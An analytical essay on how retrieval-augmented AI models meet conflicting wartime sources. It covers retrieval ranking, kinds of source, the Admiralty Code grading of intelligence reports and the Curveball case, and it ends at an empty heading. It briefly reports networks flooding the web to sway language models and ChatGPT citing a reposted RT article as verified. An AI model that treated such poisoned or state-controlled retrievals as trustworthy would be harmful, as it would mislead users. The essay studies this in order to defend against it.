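# How retrieval-augmented models should grade source reliability in wartime

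## Retrieval-augmented models and the sources they meet in a war

A retrieval-augmented model is a language model that receives documents found by a search and answers from them. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all work this way when they search the web. Models need retrieval for recent news because their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed after training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues and calls the method the default way to adapt a model to knowledge its parameters lack.

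War is a hard case for retrieval-augmented models. When users ask who fired a missile, how many people died or which army holds a town, the search may return different accounts from a defence ministry, a foreign government, an opposition channel abroad and a monitoring group.

### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks who struck a power station last night. The model first decides whether to search. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, lists recent events among the subjects that call for a search and established facts among those that do not.

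Next the model turns the question into search terms. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results and follow up with narrower queries. In a war, the choice of search terms can bias the results. "Power station missile strike" and "power station air defence debris" will return different pages, and the second phrase already contains one side's explanation.

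The search engine then compares the query with an index, a store of pages prepared in advance and usually cut into passages. Tang and colleagues describe two main methods. Sparse retrieval matches exact terms, so it is good at finding rare proper names, such as those of villages. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn the query and every passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, and the search returns the passages closest to the query. Many systems run both methods and merge the rankings. Another model may then rerank the top results, and a further step may cut text that looks redundant.

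The system adds the surviving passages to the prompt, the text the model reads before it writes, alongside the user's question. The model then writes an answer with citations. In Gemini, each citation links part of the answer to a web address, according to Google's developer guide. These links help readers check claims, but Tang and colleagues point out that the model may already have had the answer, in which case the citation only supplies a source for it. The cited statement may also be false, even if the model reports it accurately.

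Older systems run these steps once, in an order their designers fixed. In newer "agentic" systems, the model chooses the next search and when to stop. Such a system can search for a third account of the power station strike after finding two, but whether it does depends on what its training rewarded.

### What the ranking measures

In the simplest systems, the score of a document *d* for a query *q* is a measure of likeness and nothing else:

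score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*)

Here sim is typically the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which increases as their directions become more similar. The formula does not take into account who wrote the document. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, observe that a clinical guideline and an AI-generated post on the same subject may get similar vectors. A ministry's denial and a monitor's investigation of the same strike are also likely to get similar scores, because they both refer to the same place, date and weapon.

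Their remedy multiplies the similarity score by a weight for the type of source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and so on, down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. In their test on 120 health documents and ten queries, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of planted misleading documents fell only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28, and rose for two queries.

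The weights were chosen by hand for medicine, and the paper does not offer them for any other use. They would do damage if applied to a war. If a defence ministry's page has a similarity of 0.80 and a news agency's report has 0.78, the ministry leads narrowly without the weights, but by 0.72 to 0.585 with them. The enemy's defence ministry would get the same advantage.

Commercial search engines consider quality as well as topic. According to Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, its systems look for signs of expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, including whether prominent websites link to a page. OpenAI describes its ranking factors as intended to surface "relevant, reliable information". But links from prominent sites are a rough proxy for reliability in wartime, because a belligerent's foreign ministry is itself prominent and news organisations link to its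 statements in order to report them. Google adds that its relevance signals are not designed to analyse a page's viewpoint or political leaning, and that freshness counts for more when the subject is current news. Favouring fresh pages probably helps the warring parties, because their press offices can publish before any outsider reaches the scene.

The model then receives little of the information the search engine holds about a page. Anthropic's documentation lists four fields for each search result: the address, the title, the date of the last update and the content. None of them records who owns or funds the site. A developer can supply either a list of permitted domains or a list of blocked ones, but these only admit or exclude a source entirely. The model has to make any finer distinction from the text and from what it learned in training.

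The usual tests also do little to expose this weakness. Tang and colleagues report that researchers evaluate agentic systems almost exclusively on six question sets, where the evidence for each answer is in a sentence or two of a fixed public corpus older than the models. A system can do well on these without having to decide whether to trust a ministry or a monitor.

### Four kinds of source

A *belligerent source* is a government, armed force or armed group fighting in the war, or a body it controls. It knows best what it fired, where its troops are and how many it lost. It observes the enemy through reconnaissance and intercepted signals. It usually wants its own conduct to look lawful and its enemy's to look criminal. Whether it wants casualty figures to look high or low is harder to predict, since an army may hide military deaths to protect morale while its government stresses civilian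 deaths to win aid.

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, monitors what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). EEAS (2026) identifies three goals in Russian activity about Ukraine: to reduce international support for Ukraine, to portray it as the instigator of attacks, and to blame Ukrainians, including refugees, for terrorism and other destabilising acts. The message varies with the audience, encouraging war fatigue among Ukrainians and portraying Ukraine to African readers as an accomplice of local terrorist or criminal groups.

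A *non-belligerent government* is not fighting, though it may be arming, financing or trading with a country that is. It can have satellites, intercepts and diplomats on the spot, but it also wants its own policy to look justified. The EEAS is an example, since the EU backs Ukraine and has sanctioned Russian outlets. The same report says that the service's next step is to act as "the operational 'sword'" against such campaigns. The EEAS also warns that its data are a selective sample and that it does not cover all regions or languages. These are reasons to want a second source for its findings, even though they don't make the findings wrong.

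An *exile source* is an opposition group, outlet or defector outside the country reported on, usually with a stake in that country's politics. Exiles know the language and the institutions, have contacts at home and can print what the domestic press cannot. But they learn about events second-hand, through messages they may be unable to check, and a defector's inside knowledge starts going out of date the day they leave. Many exiles want to bring down the government they fled, and some want foreign powers to help.

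An *independent source* is a monitor, news organisation or investigator that no warring party controls. It works from satellite images, videos it can geolocate, interviews and, when an army allows them, visits. It often reports late. Its reputation depends on being right, but it also competes for attention and needs funding. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots and Russian state media for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, discloses support from the European Media and Information Fund. Such disclosure is ordinary good practice, and it lets readers check who funds a source, which covert outlets hide.

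### Where the kinds overlap

Sources often belong to two of these classes at once. During the war that began in Gaza in October 2023, the territory's health ministry was part of a government run by Hamas, one of the belligerents, which puts it in the first class. But a health ministry's figures can start with hospital staff recording deaths, much as they would in peacetime, so the ministry's access to the facts resembles that of a civilian registry.

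An exile newsroom that has lost its advertisers at home may depend on grants from a foreign government. It then has its own stake in the war and perhaps its funder's too. A reporter under military censorship may have an independent employer, but the army decides what can be published. Every sentence in the report can be accurate while the omissions serve the army, and a model that reads only the published text cannot tell what was left out.

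Governments also publish together. EEAS & CCD's *Analytical Report on FIMI Threats* (2026) is a joint work of the EU's diplomatic service and Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation. It bears the names of Kyrylo Budanov, head of the Ukrainian president's office, and Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief. A system that labeled the report "EU institution" based on its web address would miss that one of the co-authors is a party to the war.

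Some sources that appear to be exiles are impersonators. The EEAS describes a Chinese-aligned network, known as Spamouflage, in which one set of accounts impersonates dissidents and posts false allegations, a second spreads the posts, and a third circulates screenshots and calls for action against the real dissidents. A single reliability label per website is therefore too coarse, because who controls a source, who funds it and what access it had to the particular event can each suggest a different grade.

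### Official, state-controlled and state-linked channels

For outlets that answer to a state, the EEAS has a finer division, which Maristany de las Casas also uses:

- *Official channels* are those that a government and its representatives operate directly and openly. Russian examples are the foreign ministry and the intelligence services SVR and FSB, which publish press releases and statements.
- *State-controlled channels* are media that state-appointed bodies or the ruling party fund, manage and edit. RT, Sputnik, TASS and RIA Novosti belong here.
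- *State-linked channels* work under state oversight without disclosing it. Investigators have to establish the connection by combining several pieces of evidence. The EEAS puts War on Fakes, which presents itself as a fact-checking project, in this group.

"State-attributed" covers all three. The division is based on control and openness about that control, not accuracy. A foreign ministry's website is excellent evidence of what the ministry claims, though it may be poor evidence of what happened.

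Sources further down the list are harder for a model to recognise. It can identify TASS by name, but it cannot recognise a state link that nobody has yet exposed, and there may be many of these. The EEAS recorded 540 incidents of manipulation in 2025, attributed 35 per cent of them to Russia or China, and did not attribute the rest to either. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a source is independent.

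State media content also appears on other websites, so blocking an outlet's own domain does not catch all of it. When Maristany de las Casas asked ChatGPT in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians, it cited an English-language RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted, and it placed the article among verified sources.

### Knowledge conflict, data void and corroboration

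A *knowledge conflict* is a contradiction between retrieved documents, or between them and what the model learned in training. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) lists three causes: ambiguous names, outdated documents, and false or misleading information. All three occur in war. Two villages may share a name, the first night's death toll may stay online after the count has doubled, or a source may lie. Two honest sources can also disagree because they count different things, for example when one counts only the identified dead and the other includes the missing. These causes call for different treatment, because choosing the most recent document resolves a conflict caused by outdated information but not one caused by a lie.

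A *data void* is a subject on which a search finds few or no trustworthy pages. Whoever publishes there first, or most, can fill the results. A strike in a town with no resident correspondents creates a data void within minutes. In her foreword to the EEAS report, Kallas states that operators already flood the internet with false information to influence language models. Maristany de las Casas holds that limited access to data makes it impossible to tell whether this is happening on a large scale.

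*Corroboration* is support for a claim from a source that did not get it from the first source. RT and the Azerbaijani site that copied it count as one source. Ten newspapers quoting the same general also count as one, unless one of them sent a reporter to check. The distinction matters for models because repeating a claim from a less credible source can be enough to reverse a model's preference between two accounts, as Schuster and colleagues found.

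When these sources disagree, the model has to decide how probable each account is and how to word its answer. It might name the likelier account, lay out the dispute, or say that the evidence does not settle the matter. The obvious shortcuts all have drawbacks. Excluding belligerents removes the only people who know for certain whether they fired. Counting pages favors whoever publishes the most, and the Russian-aligned Pravda network alone publishes about 10,000 articles a day across 101 websites. Giving both sides equal space puts a bare denial on the same footing as a documented investigation, and waiting for independent monitors can leave the user without an answer for weeks. Intelligence services have long faced the same problem, and they grade the source and the report separately.

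## How intelligence services grade sources and reports

Intelligence services often grade a raw report before it reaches the analyst who will use it, with a letter for the source and a number for the information. A grade of "B2" means the source is usually reliable and the report is probably true. The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed the system during the Second World War, according to *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025). It is usually called the Admiralty Code or, because NATO's joint doctrine also uses it, the NATO System.

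### The letters and the numbers

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gives the labels from the US Army's combat intelligence manual of 1971:

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Accuracy of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
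| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The Army called the second scale "accuracy" and NATO calls it "credibility". Both terms refer to whether the reported fact is true, not whether someone copied the message correctly.

NATO's 2003 standard describes the ends of each scale more fully. An A source is "tried and trusted", while an E source "has proved unworthy of any confidence". A report gets a 1 when it comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject. It gets a 5 if it flatly contradicts earlier reporting or describes the target behaving very differently from usual. In the newer wording that Kelly and colleagues showed their participants, the label for 1 is "completely credible" and no longer mentions other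 sources.

Under the Army manual, raters judge reliability by estimating, mainly from experience, how often the source's reports turn out to be true. They judge accuracy from everything else they know about the subject. Keeping the two ratings separate allows later corrections that a single merged score would not. If an investigator exposes a trusted news site as a front for a security service, an analyst can lower the reliability letter on all its old reports and see which of them still have outside support.

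A rater gives F to a source with no track record and 6 to information that can't be compared with anything else. Both grades mean that the rater lacks the evidence to judge, whereas an E is a judgment that the source is unreliable. A programmer who converted the letters A to F into the scores 5 to 0 would therefore wrongly rank a first-time eyewitness, rated F, below a proven liar, rated E.

People also seem to make the mistake of reading F, "cannot be judged", as something close to "bad". Samet asked Army officers how likely a report from an F source was to carry each of the six numbers. Among those who thought the two scales were linked, the average answers, scaled to add up to one, were 0.21 for "improbable" and only 0.09 for "confirmed". Samet also complained that F and 6 made it easy for raters to avoid judging difficult cases.

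### Three reports on one strike

Suppose again that a missile has hit a power station, and that three reports arrive, all invented here for illustration.

The attacking army's spokesman announces that its aircraft fired the missile. Investigators have caught him in false statements many times, so he is graded E. But a foreign government's radar data and a monitoring group's analysis of the debris, obtained separately, both indicate that his air force fired it. The report is therefore graded E1, a true statement from an unreliable source, and a system that discarded everything from E sources would lose this admission.

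The monitoring group, which has a long record of accurate counts, reports that 40 workers died in the turbine hall. Nobody else has a figure yet, but 40 is the size of a normal night shift, so the rater marks the report A2. Two days later the workers turn up alive in a shelter. The group's informant had counted the names on a staff roster. The rater changes the 2 to a 5 but leaves the A, since this is one mistake in a long record. The A2 was still reasonable on the first night, because a grade reflects the evidence available at the time and doesn't guarantee that the claim is true.

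Finally, a social media channel, opened the same evening, posts that the army kept a drone workshop inside the station. Nobody knows who runs the channel, and no other information exists about that part of the building. The grade is F6, and the right response is to look for more evidence. A model that has to answer at once could leave the claim out, or include it with its source and a note that nothing confirms or contradicts it, but it would be wrong to call the claim false.

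### How far the two grades move together

In practice, raters rarely give a grade like E1. Baker, McKendry and Mace, whose 1968 study Samet summarises, examined reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried both grades. Among those that did, the two grades matched (A1, B2, C3 and so on) in 87 per cent, and 74 per cent were graded B2, so the grades were little help to an analyst choosing between reports.

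Some correlation is expected, because good sources tend to give true reports. But raters may also be copying one grade from the other. Kelly and colleagues cite 1978 research suggesting that raters use the source's reliability as a cue to the information's credibility, and not the reverse. We cannot tell from the field exercise how much of the matching came from each cause.

A follow-up study by Baker and Mace suggests that accuracy, the numbered grade, is harder to get right than reliability. Officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answer about 14 per cent of the time for reliability and 49 per cent for accuracy. A flow diagram that broke the decision into simple steps did not help.

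Samet's experiment tested 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the scales before. They completed written tasks and repeated most of them two weeks later. Ten of the captains treated the two scales as independent, as the manual required. The other 27 expected a source rated C to provide a report rated 3, a source rated D to provide a report rated 4, and so on. When asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

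Samet concluded that assuming the two grades are independent was wrong in logic as well as in practice. If an analyst knows only who sent a report, the sender's reliability is the best available estimate of whether the report is true. That reasoning is sound, but it does not follow that raters should merge the grades, just as doctors record both a patient's height and weight even though the two are correlated.

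The more serious danger is double counting. Samet paraphrases the manual's definition of accuracy as the probability that the fact is true "in light of all other available information", which leaves it unclear whether that information includes the source's record. If the rater lets the record influence the accuracy number, and the reader then combines that number with the reliability letter, the record counts twice. A language model that assigns both grades after reading a page once could easily make the same mistake. Its designers could try having it grade the claim with the source's name removed, and grade the source without seeing the claim.

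### What the grades mean as probabilities

Samet also asked the captains to turn the grades into probabilities. They imagined a report that their camp would come under attack the next day, marked with a single letter or number, and estimated the chance that the attack would happen. These were the average answers:

| Letter alone | Average probability | Number alone | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
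| A | 0.86 | 1 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.73 | 2 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.57 | 3 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.36 | 4 | 0.38 |
| E | 0.18 | 5 | 0.21 |

The captains' individual answers varied widely around these averages, from 0.40 to 0.80 for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". At least one captain gave "not usually reliable" a 0.70, almost the average for "usually reliable". The captains agreed much more on order. When Samet compared how each pair of captains ranked the 25 combinations of letter and number, the average correlation was 0.89. A reader can therefore usually infer from the code which of two reports the rater thought stronger, but only roughly how strong the rater thought either one was.

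Converting a grade to a fixed probability, such as 0.85 for "usually reliable" (B), is risky. Samet's captains gave about 0.85 to "completely reliable" and an average of 0.73 to "usually reliable". Using 0.73 instead would not be safe either, because it reflects how 37 people interpreted the phrase. Samet did not check how often B sources were actually right.

Raters' probability estimates must be checked against outcomes to be usable. Of all the reports to which a rater gives a 70 per cent chance of being true, about 70 per cent should turn out to be true. Samet proposed this test and expected "formidable problems" in getting raters to pass it. War also makes the test harder to apply, because many claims are never confirmed or refuted, and those that are may not be typical.

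Even an accurate record of how often a source is right does not give the probability that its next claim is true, because some claims are likelier than others before anyone reports them. Suppose a source is right nine times in ten. Its report that shelling continued in a town that comes under fire every day is close to certain, but a reader should still doubt its report that the two armies have agreed to merge. A likelihood ratio, the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by the probability of the report if the claim is false, avoids this problem by measuring the report's strength separately from the claim's initial plausibility.

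### When the grades disagree

In another of Samet's tasks, the captains chose between two reports, each predicting an attack on a different camp. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number, as with A3 against C1. Across 100 such pairs, the captains chose the report with the better number 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second. Only one captain chose the report with the better letter in most pairs in both sessions.

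Their probabilities showed the same preference. On average, they gave an A5 report a 0.38 chance of being true and an E1 report about 0.75. Moving from A to E lowered the probability by 0.28 on average, while moving from 1 to 5 lowered it by 0.61. Two steps down the letter scale therefore lowered the probability about as much as one step down the number scale.

The captains' preference is reasonable when the number is right. If independent sources have confirmed a claim, the reliability of the original source hardly matters. But the same preference makes a mistaken 1 dangerous, because a reader who sees "confirmed" will largely ignore a low letter grade.

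Later research found a more even balance between the two grades. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, tested small samples of intelligence analysts and found no evidence that they weighted the grades unequally. Kelly and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 74 analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, and a second one with 175 members of the public. Participants rated combinations of grades, shown without a report, on sliders from 0 to 100. Among the analysts, the letter and the number affected the ratings by similar amounts.

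When Kelly and colleagues asked analysts how likely the information was to be accurate, the analysts rated E1 slightly above A5, but when asked how trustworthy the information was, they rated A5 above E1. Both questions were about the information, but the word "trustworthy" apparently made the analysts think about the source. Members of the public also rated A5 as more trustworthy than E1, though they saw no clear difference in accuracy. Anyone who writes instructions for a model should therefore not assume that "Is this trustworthy?" and "Is this true?" will produce the same ranking. These results come from people, so a designer would have to test whether a given model behaves the same way.

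Mandel and colleagues had analysts judge the same grades twice and found that their answers were less consistent for mismatched grades, such as A5, than for matching ones, such as A1. Kelly and colleagues suspected that this result came from the scoring rule, which penalised pairs of answers near the middle of the scale, where answers about mismatched grades tend to fall. Under their own rule, the analysts were least consistent on matching grades and most consistent on moderate mismatches such as A3. But their rule mildly penalises extreme answers, so it is biased in the opposite direction, and whether mismatched grades make analysts less consistent is still an open question.

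Samet's captains were also inconsistent in their own judgments. Kelly and colleagues report that Samet compared the captains' choices between reports with the probabilities they had given to the same grades. The choices and probabilities did not clearly agree in a third of the cases.

### Objections and repairs

A single reliability grade hides how much a source's accuracy varies by subject. Suppose a defence ministry issues 100 statements in a year. Ninety concern visits, appointments and road closures, and all of them are true. Ten concern responsibility for civilian deaths, and three of those are true. Overall, 93 per cent of the statements are true, which would suggest an A or a B, but the figure is only 30 per cent on the subject users are most likely to ask about. Samet suggested keeping separate ratings for the different kinds of information that a frequently used source supplies.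 This would help a great deal in wartime, though each rating would rest on fewer cases, and a percentage based on ten statements is weak evidence.

A source can also build a good record in order to deceive. A covert outlet may publish accurate local news for a year and then one false story about a massacre. Its letter grade will be highest when it publishes the false story, because it had no reason to lie before then. The rater has to ask what the source stands to gain from this particular claim and how it could have learned it, because finer scoring will not solve the problem. A simple precaution is to not rely on an outlet's record on minor matters when it first makes a claim with serious military or political consequences.

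"Confirmed by other sources" means little if the other sources are copies, like the Azerbaijani repost of RT's article. The rules could require raters to name the original source of each account before giving a 1, and to give a 2 or lower if two accounts lead to the same person. The 1971 label also describes the evidence, while the labels below it, such as "probably true" and "improbable", describe how likely the claim is. Samet asked what should happen when a few sources confirm one another on a highly improbable item. On a literal reading of the label, the item gets a 1.

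The number scale is also biased towards the expected. Under NATO's wording, a report that conflicts with a target's established pattern gets a 5. Armies try to do what their enemies do not expect, so the first true report of a new weapon or a surprise offensive may look improbable for the same reason it is important. A 5 on such a report should prompt a search for more evidence, especially if the source was in a position to know.

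Samet's main proposal was to replace the pair of grades with one figure, the likelihood that the report is true, taking into account the source, other reports, the situation, the time and the place. Intelligence staff would still keep and update a record of each source's reliability, but as one input to that figure. NATO analysts had already argued for a numerical system in 1970, saying that numbers would work across languages and in automated systems. Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 did not. Asked what it should look like, 18 wanted words and numbers together, 11 wanted numbers only and 8 wanted words only.

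A single probability shows how likely a rater thinks a report is to be true, which the letter and number grades do not. But a reader who sees "0.6" cannot tell whether a good source said something odd or a bad source said something plausible. Those cases need different follow-up, and new evidence affects them differently. A retrieval-augmented model has little reason to choose between the two methods, since the grades take little space to store. It can keep the letter, the number and a sentence of reasons for each, and calculate a probability only when an answer needs one.

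More than 80 per cent of the captains mainly blamed intelligence officers' inability to use the ratings correctly, rather than the scales. They may have been partly right, since they scored 64 per cent in a short quiz on the wording of the grades.

### What American directives require

The letter and number apply to raw reports. For finished analysis, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence has separate rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, summarises them as requiring analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on the available intelligence, and to follow a list of tradecraft standards. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* discusses two of these standards that bear directly on conflicting reports. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources,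 and they must express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgments. A companion directive, ICD 206, requires analysts to cite the sources behind a published product, much as a chatbot links to web pages. It also requires them to describe what affects the quality of those sources, which a link alone does not do.

American analysts also attach high, moderate or low confidence to their judgments. Confidence is meant to be different from probability. An analyst might think an attack 60 per cent likely on the strength of excellent sources or a single rumour. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, says explicit criteria for the three levels would let analysts convey how certain they are of their data, sources, assumptions and methods. It adds that US agencies have generally not used the levels this way, and that attempts to correct this have largely failed.

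Kelly and colleagues also object to the theory behind the official advice to assign probability and confidence independently. They argue that a 99 per cent probability leaves almost no room for error above it, so pairing it with low confidence makes little sense. They cite experiments by Irwin and Mandel in which both analysts and members of the public treated the two as related. In a model's answers, a plain sentence is probably safer than a confidence label because it can tell the reader why a claim is uncertain, as in "One monitoring group reports this, and nobody else has reached the site."

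Supervisors can check finished reports against the tradecraft standards, but they need several raters to do it reliably. Individual raters agree poorly even after training, while the combined ratings of three or more people are much more consistent. Running the same language model several times would be a weaker safeguard than using several people, since the runs are likely to make the same mistakes.

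All of these rules depend on the analyst knowing who first made a claim and how it was passed on. The American analysts who relied on the Iraqi source known as Curveball did not know this.

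## How grading failed with Curveball and the Iraqi exile reports

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies declared with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and added that it could make more in factories mounted on trucks. The claim about the trucks relied almost entirely on an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. The Germans would not let the Americans question him. A commission appointed by President George W. Bush, known as the WMD Commission or the Silberman-Robb Commission after its chairmen, traced the failure in a report of March 2005. The Senate's intelligence committee published its own findings in 2004 and 2006.

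### From an asylum claim to the Security Council

Curveball's real name was Rafid Alwan al-Janabi, according to *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton, 2019). He flew to Munich on a tourist visa in November 1999. The Los Angeles Times, in *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, reports that he first told immigration officials he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. Then he changed his story and said he had led a team that equipped trucks to brew germs. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001.

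Curveball's statements passed through several offices before they reached the CIA. He spoke Arabic, some English and later some German. The BND wrote summaries in German, and a team from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in Munich translated them into English and summarised them again. The DIA's human intelligence branch, Defense HUMINT, then sent the reports to the CIA's weapons centre, WINPAC, and to other agencies. CIA artists turned Curveball's rough sketches into detailed drawings of the trucks, which analysts then studied.

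Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 of these reports in under two years. In December 2000 the agencies still wrote that a single source "suggests" Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 WINPAC judged that Iraq was producing at least three agents, and a year later the joint National Intelligence Estimate contained the high-confidence verdict. Curveball provided no new information during that year. According to the Los Angeles Times, the caveats disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed.

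On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council about an eyewitness to the mobile factories, whose account he said was "corroborated by other sources" (Prados, 2007, *The Record on Curveball*). The invasion began the next month. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no evidence of any such factories. The CIA finally interviewed Curveball in March 2004. In May it declared his reports fabricated and recalled them, but tracing them all took more than a month.

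### A conduit that checked nothing

Defense HUMINT never tried to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth. One of its officials told the commission that the service was only a "conduit" and that a source counted as validated once analysts believed the information. This rule removes the separate grade for the source, because anyone with a plausible story is treated as reliable.

The commission answered that analysts can test only whether a story is consistent, technically possible and in keeping with the access the source claims. The officers who collect the reports have to find out whether the source really had that access, what his motives are and whether a hostile service controls him. That is harder when a foreign service handles the source, but the CIA's own operations officers routinely tried. When some of them complained in February 2003 that nobody had vetted Curveball, a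 Defense HUMINT division chief wrote that he was "shocked" by the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable.

Vetting might not have exposed Curveball before the war, because the most damaging evidence was in Iraq. Investigators later found a personnel file there showing that his employer had fired him in 1995, just when he claimed the truck programme began. He also said that an accident at the site had killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed that he was abroad at the time.

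But there were warning signs in Germany. The BND had told the Americans that Curveball spoke no English. In May 2000 it let one American, a doctor working with the CIA, meet him to take a blood sample, which might show exposure to a germ weapon. The result was inconclusive, but the doctor noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a bad hangover. By early 2001 the BND was describing him as "out of control", and he largely stopped cooperating that year, after Germany granted him asylum. The CIA later concluded that he had probably wanted asylum all along.

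All of this justified telling readers that nobody could yet judge his reliability, which is grade F in the Admiralty Code, though it didn't prove he was lying, since honest refugees also drink and tire of questions. The estimate instead described him as a defector "deemed credible" by the intelligence agencies. The commission thought the analysts meant only that his account was technically plausible, but a policymaker would naturally have read the phrase as a judgment of the man.

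### Technical detail as a sign of truth

In December 2002 an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to decide how much to trust Curveball. The WINPAC analyst argued that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. American contractors had examined the design he described and found it would work.

All this was weak evidence. The contractors had tested whether the trucks were possible, not whether Iraq had built any. Curveball had trained as a chemical engineer and had worked at the Baghdad design centre he named, so he could have described workable equipment whether he had built germ trucks or was inventing them. If such a description is about equally likely in both cases, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should hardly change anyone's mind.

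Satellite images were similarly weak corroboration. Analysts found buildings at the locations Curveball had named and treated the match as corroboration, although they saw no sign of the mobile plants. The chief of the CIA operations group responsible for Germany objected that the match proved only that Curveball had been there. According to the Los Angeles Times, the WINPAC analyst said she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, and the group chief replied that Curveball had got them there too.

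Curveball's vagueness also helped him. He could not say which microbes the trucks were meant to grow, and a BND analyst told the newspaper that Curveball would have been easier to disbelieve if he had claimed to be a weapons expert. Precision and gaps can each be a sign of honesty, depending on the case, but an analyst who counts both in a source's favour is no longer testing the source.

Some of the detail may have come from the people passing the story on. Powell told the Security Council that his source was present at the fatal accident. BND officials told the newspaper that Curveball had only heard rumours of it, but the commission recorded him as claiming to have been there. The German officials' version is not conclusive, because they were speaking anonymously after the disaster and had their service's reputation to protect. The interview transcripts might have settled it, but the BND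 refused to give them to the CIA in January 2003.

### The wall at Djerf al-Naddaf

Curveball said he had helped to assemble a germ truck at Djerf al-Naddaf, a group of warehouses southeast of Baghdad, and that the trucks drove in and out at either end of one building. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the trucks' path. American analysts set this aside, suggesting the wall might be a temporary structure put up to mislead anyone viewing satellite images.

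They had some reason to suspect a trick, because Iraq had hidden a real germ weapons programme from UN inspectors until 1995. George Tenet, the CIA's director, still defended the suspicion in 2004. In his speech *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, he recalled that the UN had searched for years without success until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

The mistake was to let the possibility of a trick cancel the evidence completely. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an analyst gives Curveball's story an 80 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1. The chance of seeing such a wall is 20 per cent if the story is true, because Iraq might have built a decoy, and 80 per cent if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25, which reduces the odds to 1 to 1. Even an analyst who still believes in Iraqi deception should therefore lower the story's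 probability from 80 per cent to 50.

The CIA's analysts applied the same reasoning to the trucks. In one memorandum for a senior policymaker, they took years of fruitless UN searches as a sign that the production units were "well hidden". The searches would have found the same empty sites if there were no trucks, so an analyst who reasons this way needs to say in advance what a search would find in that case.

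UN inspectors reached Djerf al-Naddaf on 8 February 2003, three days after Powell's speech. A microbiologist climbed in through a metal flap in the wall, scraped samples from the floor and walls, and found no trace of germ agents. A British inspector saw that the building had no doors where Curveball had said they were, and that a solid wall about six feet high surrounded most of it. The United States did not withdraw the claim, although the invasion was still more than a month away.

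### Three more sources, one report each

The estimate attributed the mobile factories to "multiple sources". Besides Curveball there were three, each of whom had supplied a single report on them. One, another asylum seeker, said in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for making germ weapons, but retracted this in October 2003. Another, a defector introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, described mobile research laboratories but said he did not know exactly what they researched. The third reported fermentation units on trucks and railway cars.

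The phrase "multiple sources" was literally true, but it hid the fact that about a hundred reports came from Curveball and only three from other sources. It also combined claims about a research laboratory with claims about a weapons factory. The commission called all three of the other sources problematic, and the Los Angeles Times called them frauds.

The intelligence services also drew confidence from one another. BND officials told the newspaper that the Americans kept assuring them that there were three or four other sources. McLaughlin later said he took Germany's permission to use the material publicly as a sign that the BND trusted it. A BND supervisor who watched Powell's speech assumed the Americans "must have tons of stuff" from satellites and special forces. The head of the CIA's European division, Tyler Drumheller, also assumed there was other evidence, and told the commission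 he could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

After the invasion, Curveball became a source of corroboration for his own claims. American troops found two trailers full of equipment, and when the BND showed him photographs, he said that some of the parts resembled ones he had installed. Within days the CIA and the DIA published a paper that presented the trailers, which were for making hydrogen, as germ factories. When the DIA ordered a review, the only one of 15 analysts who still agreed had helped write the paper.

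### What the CIA's leaders say they were told

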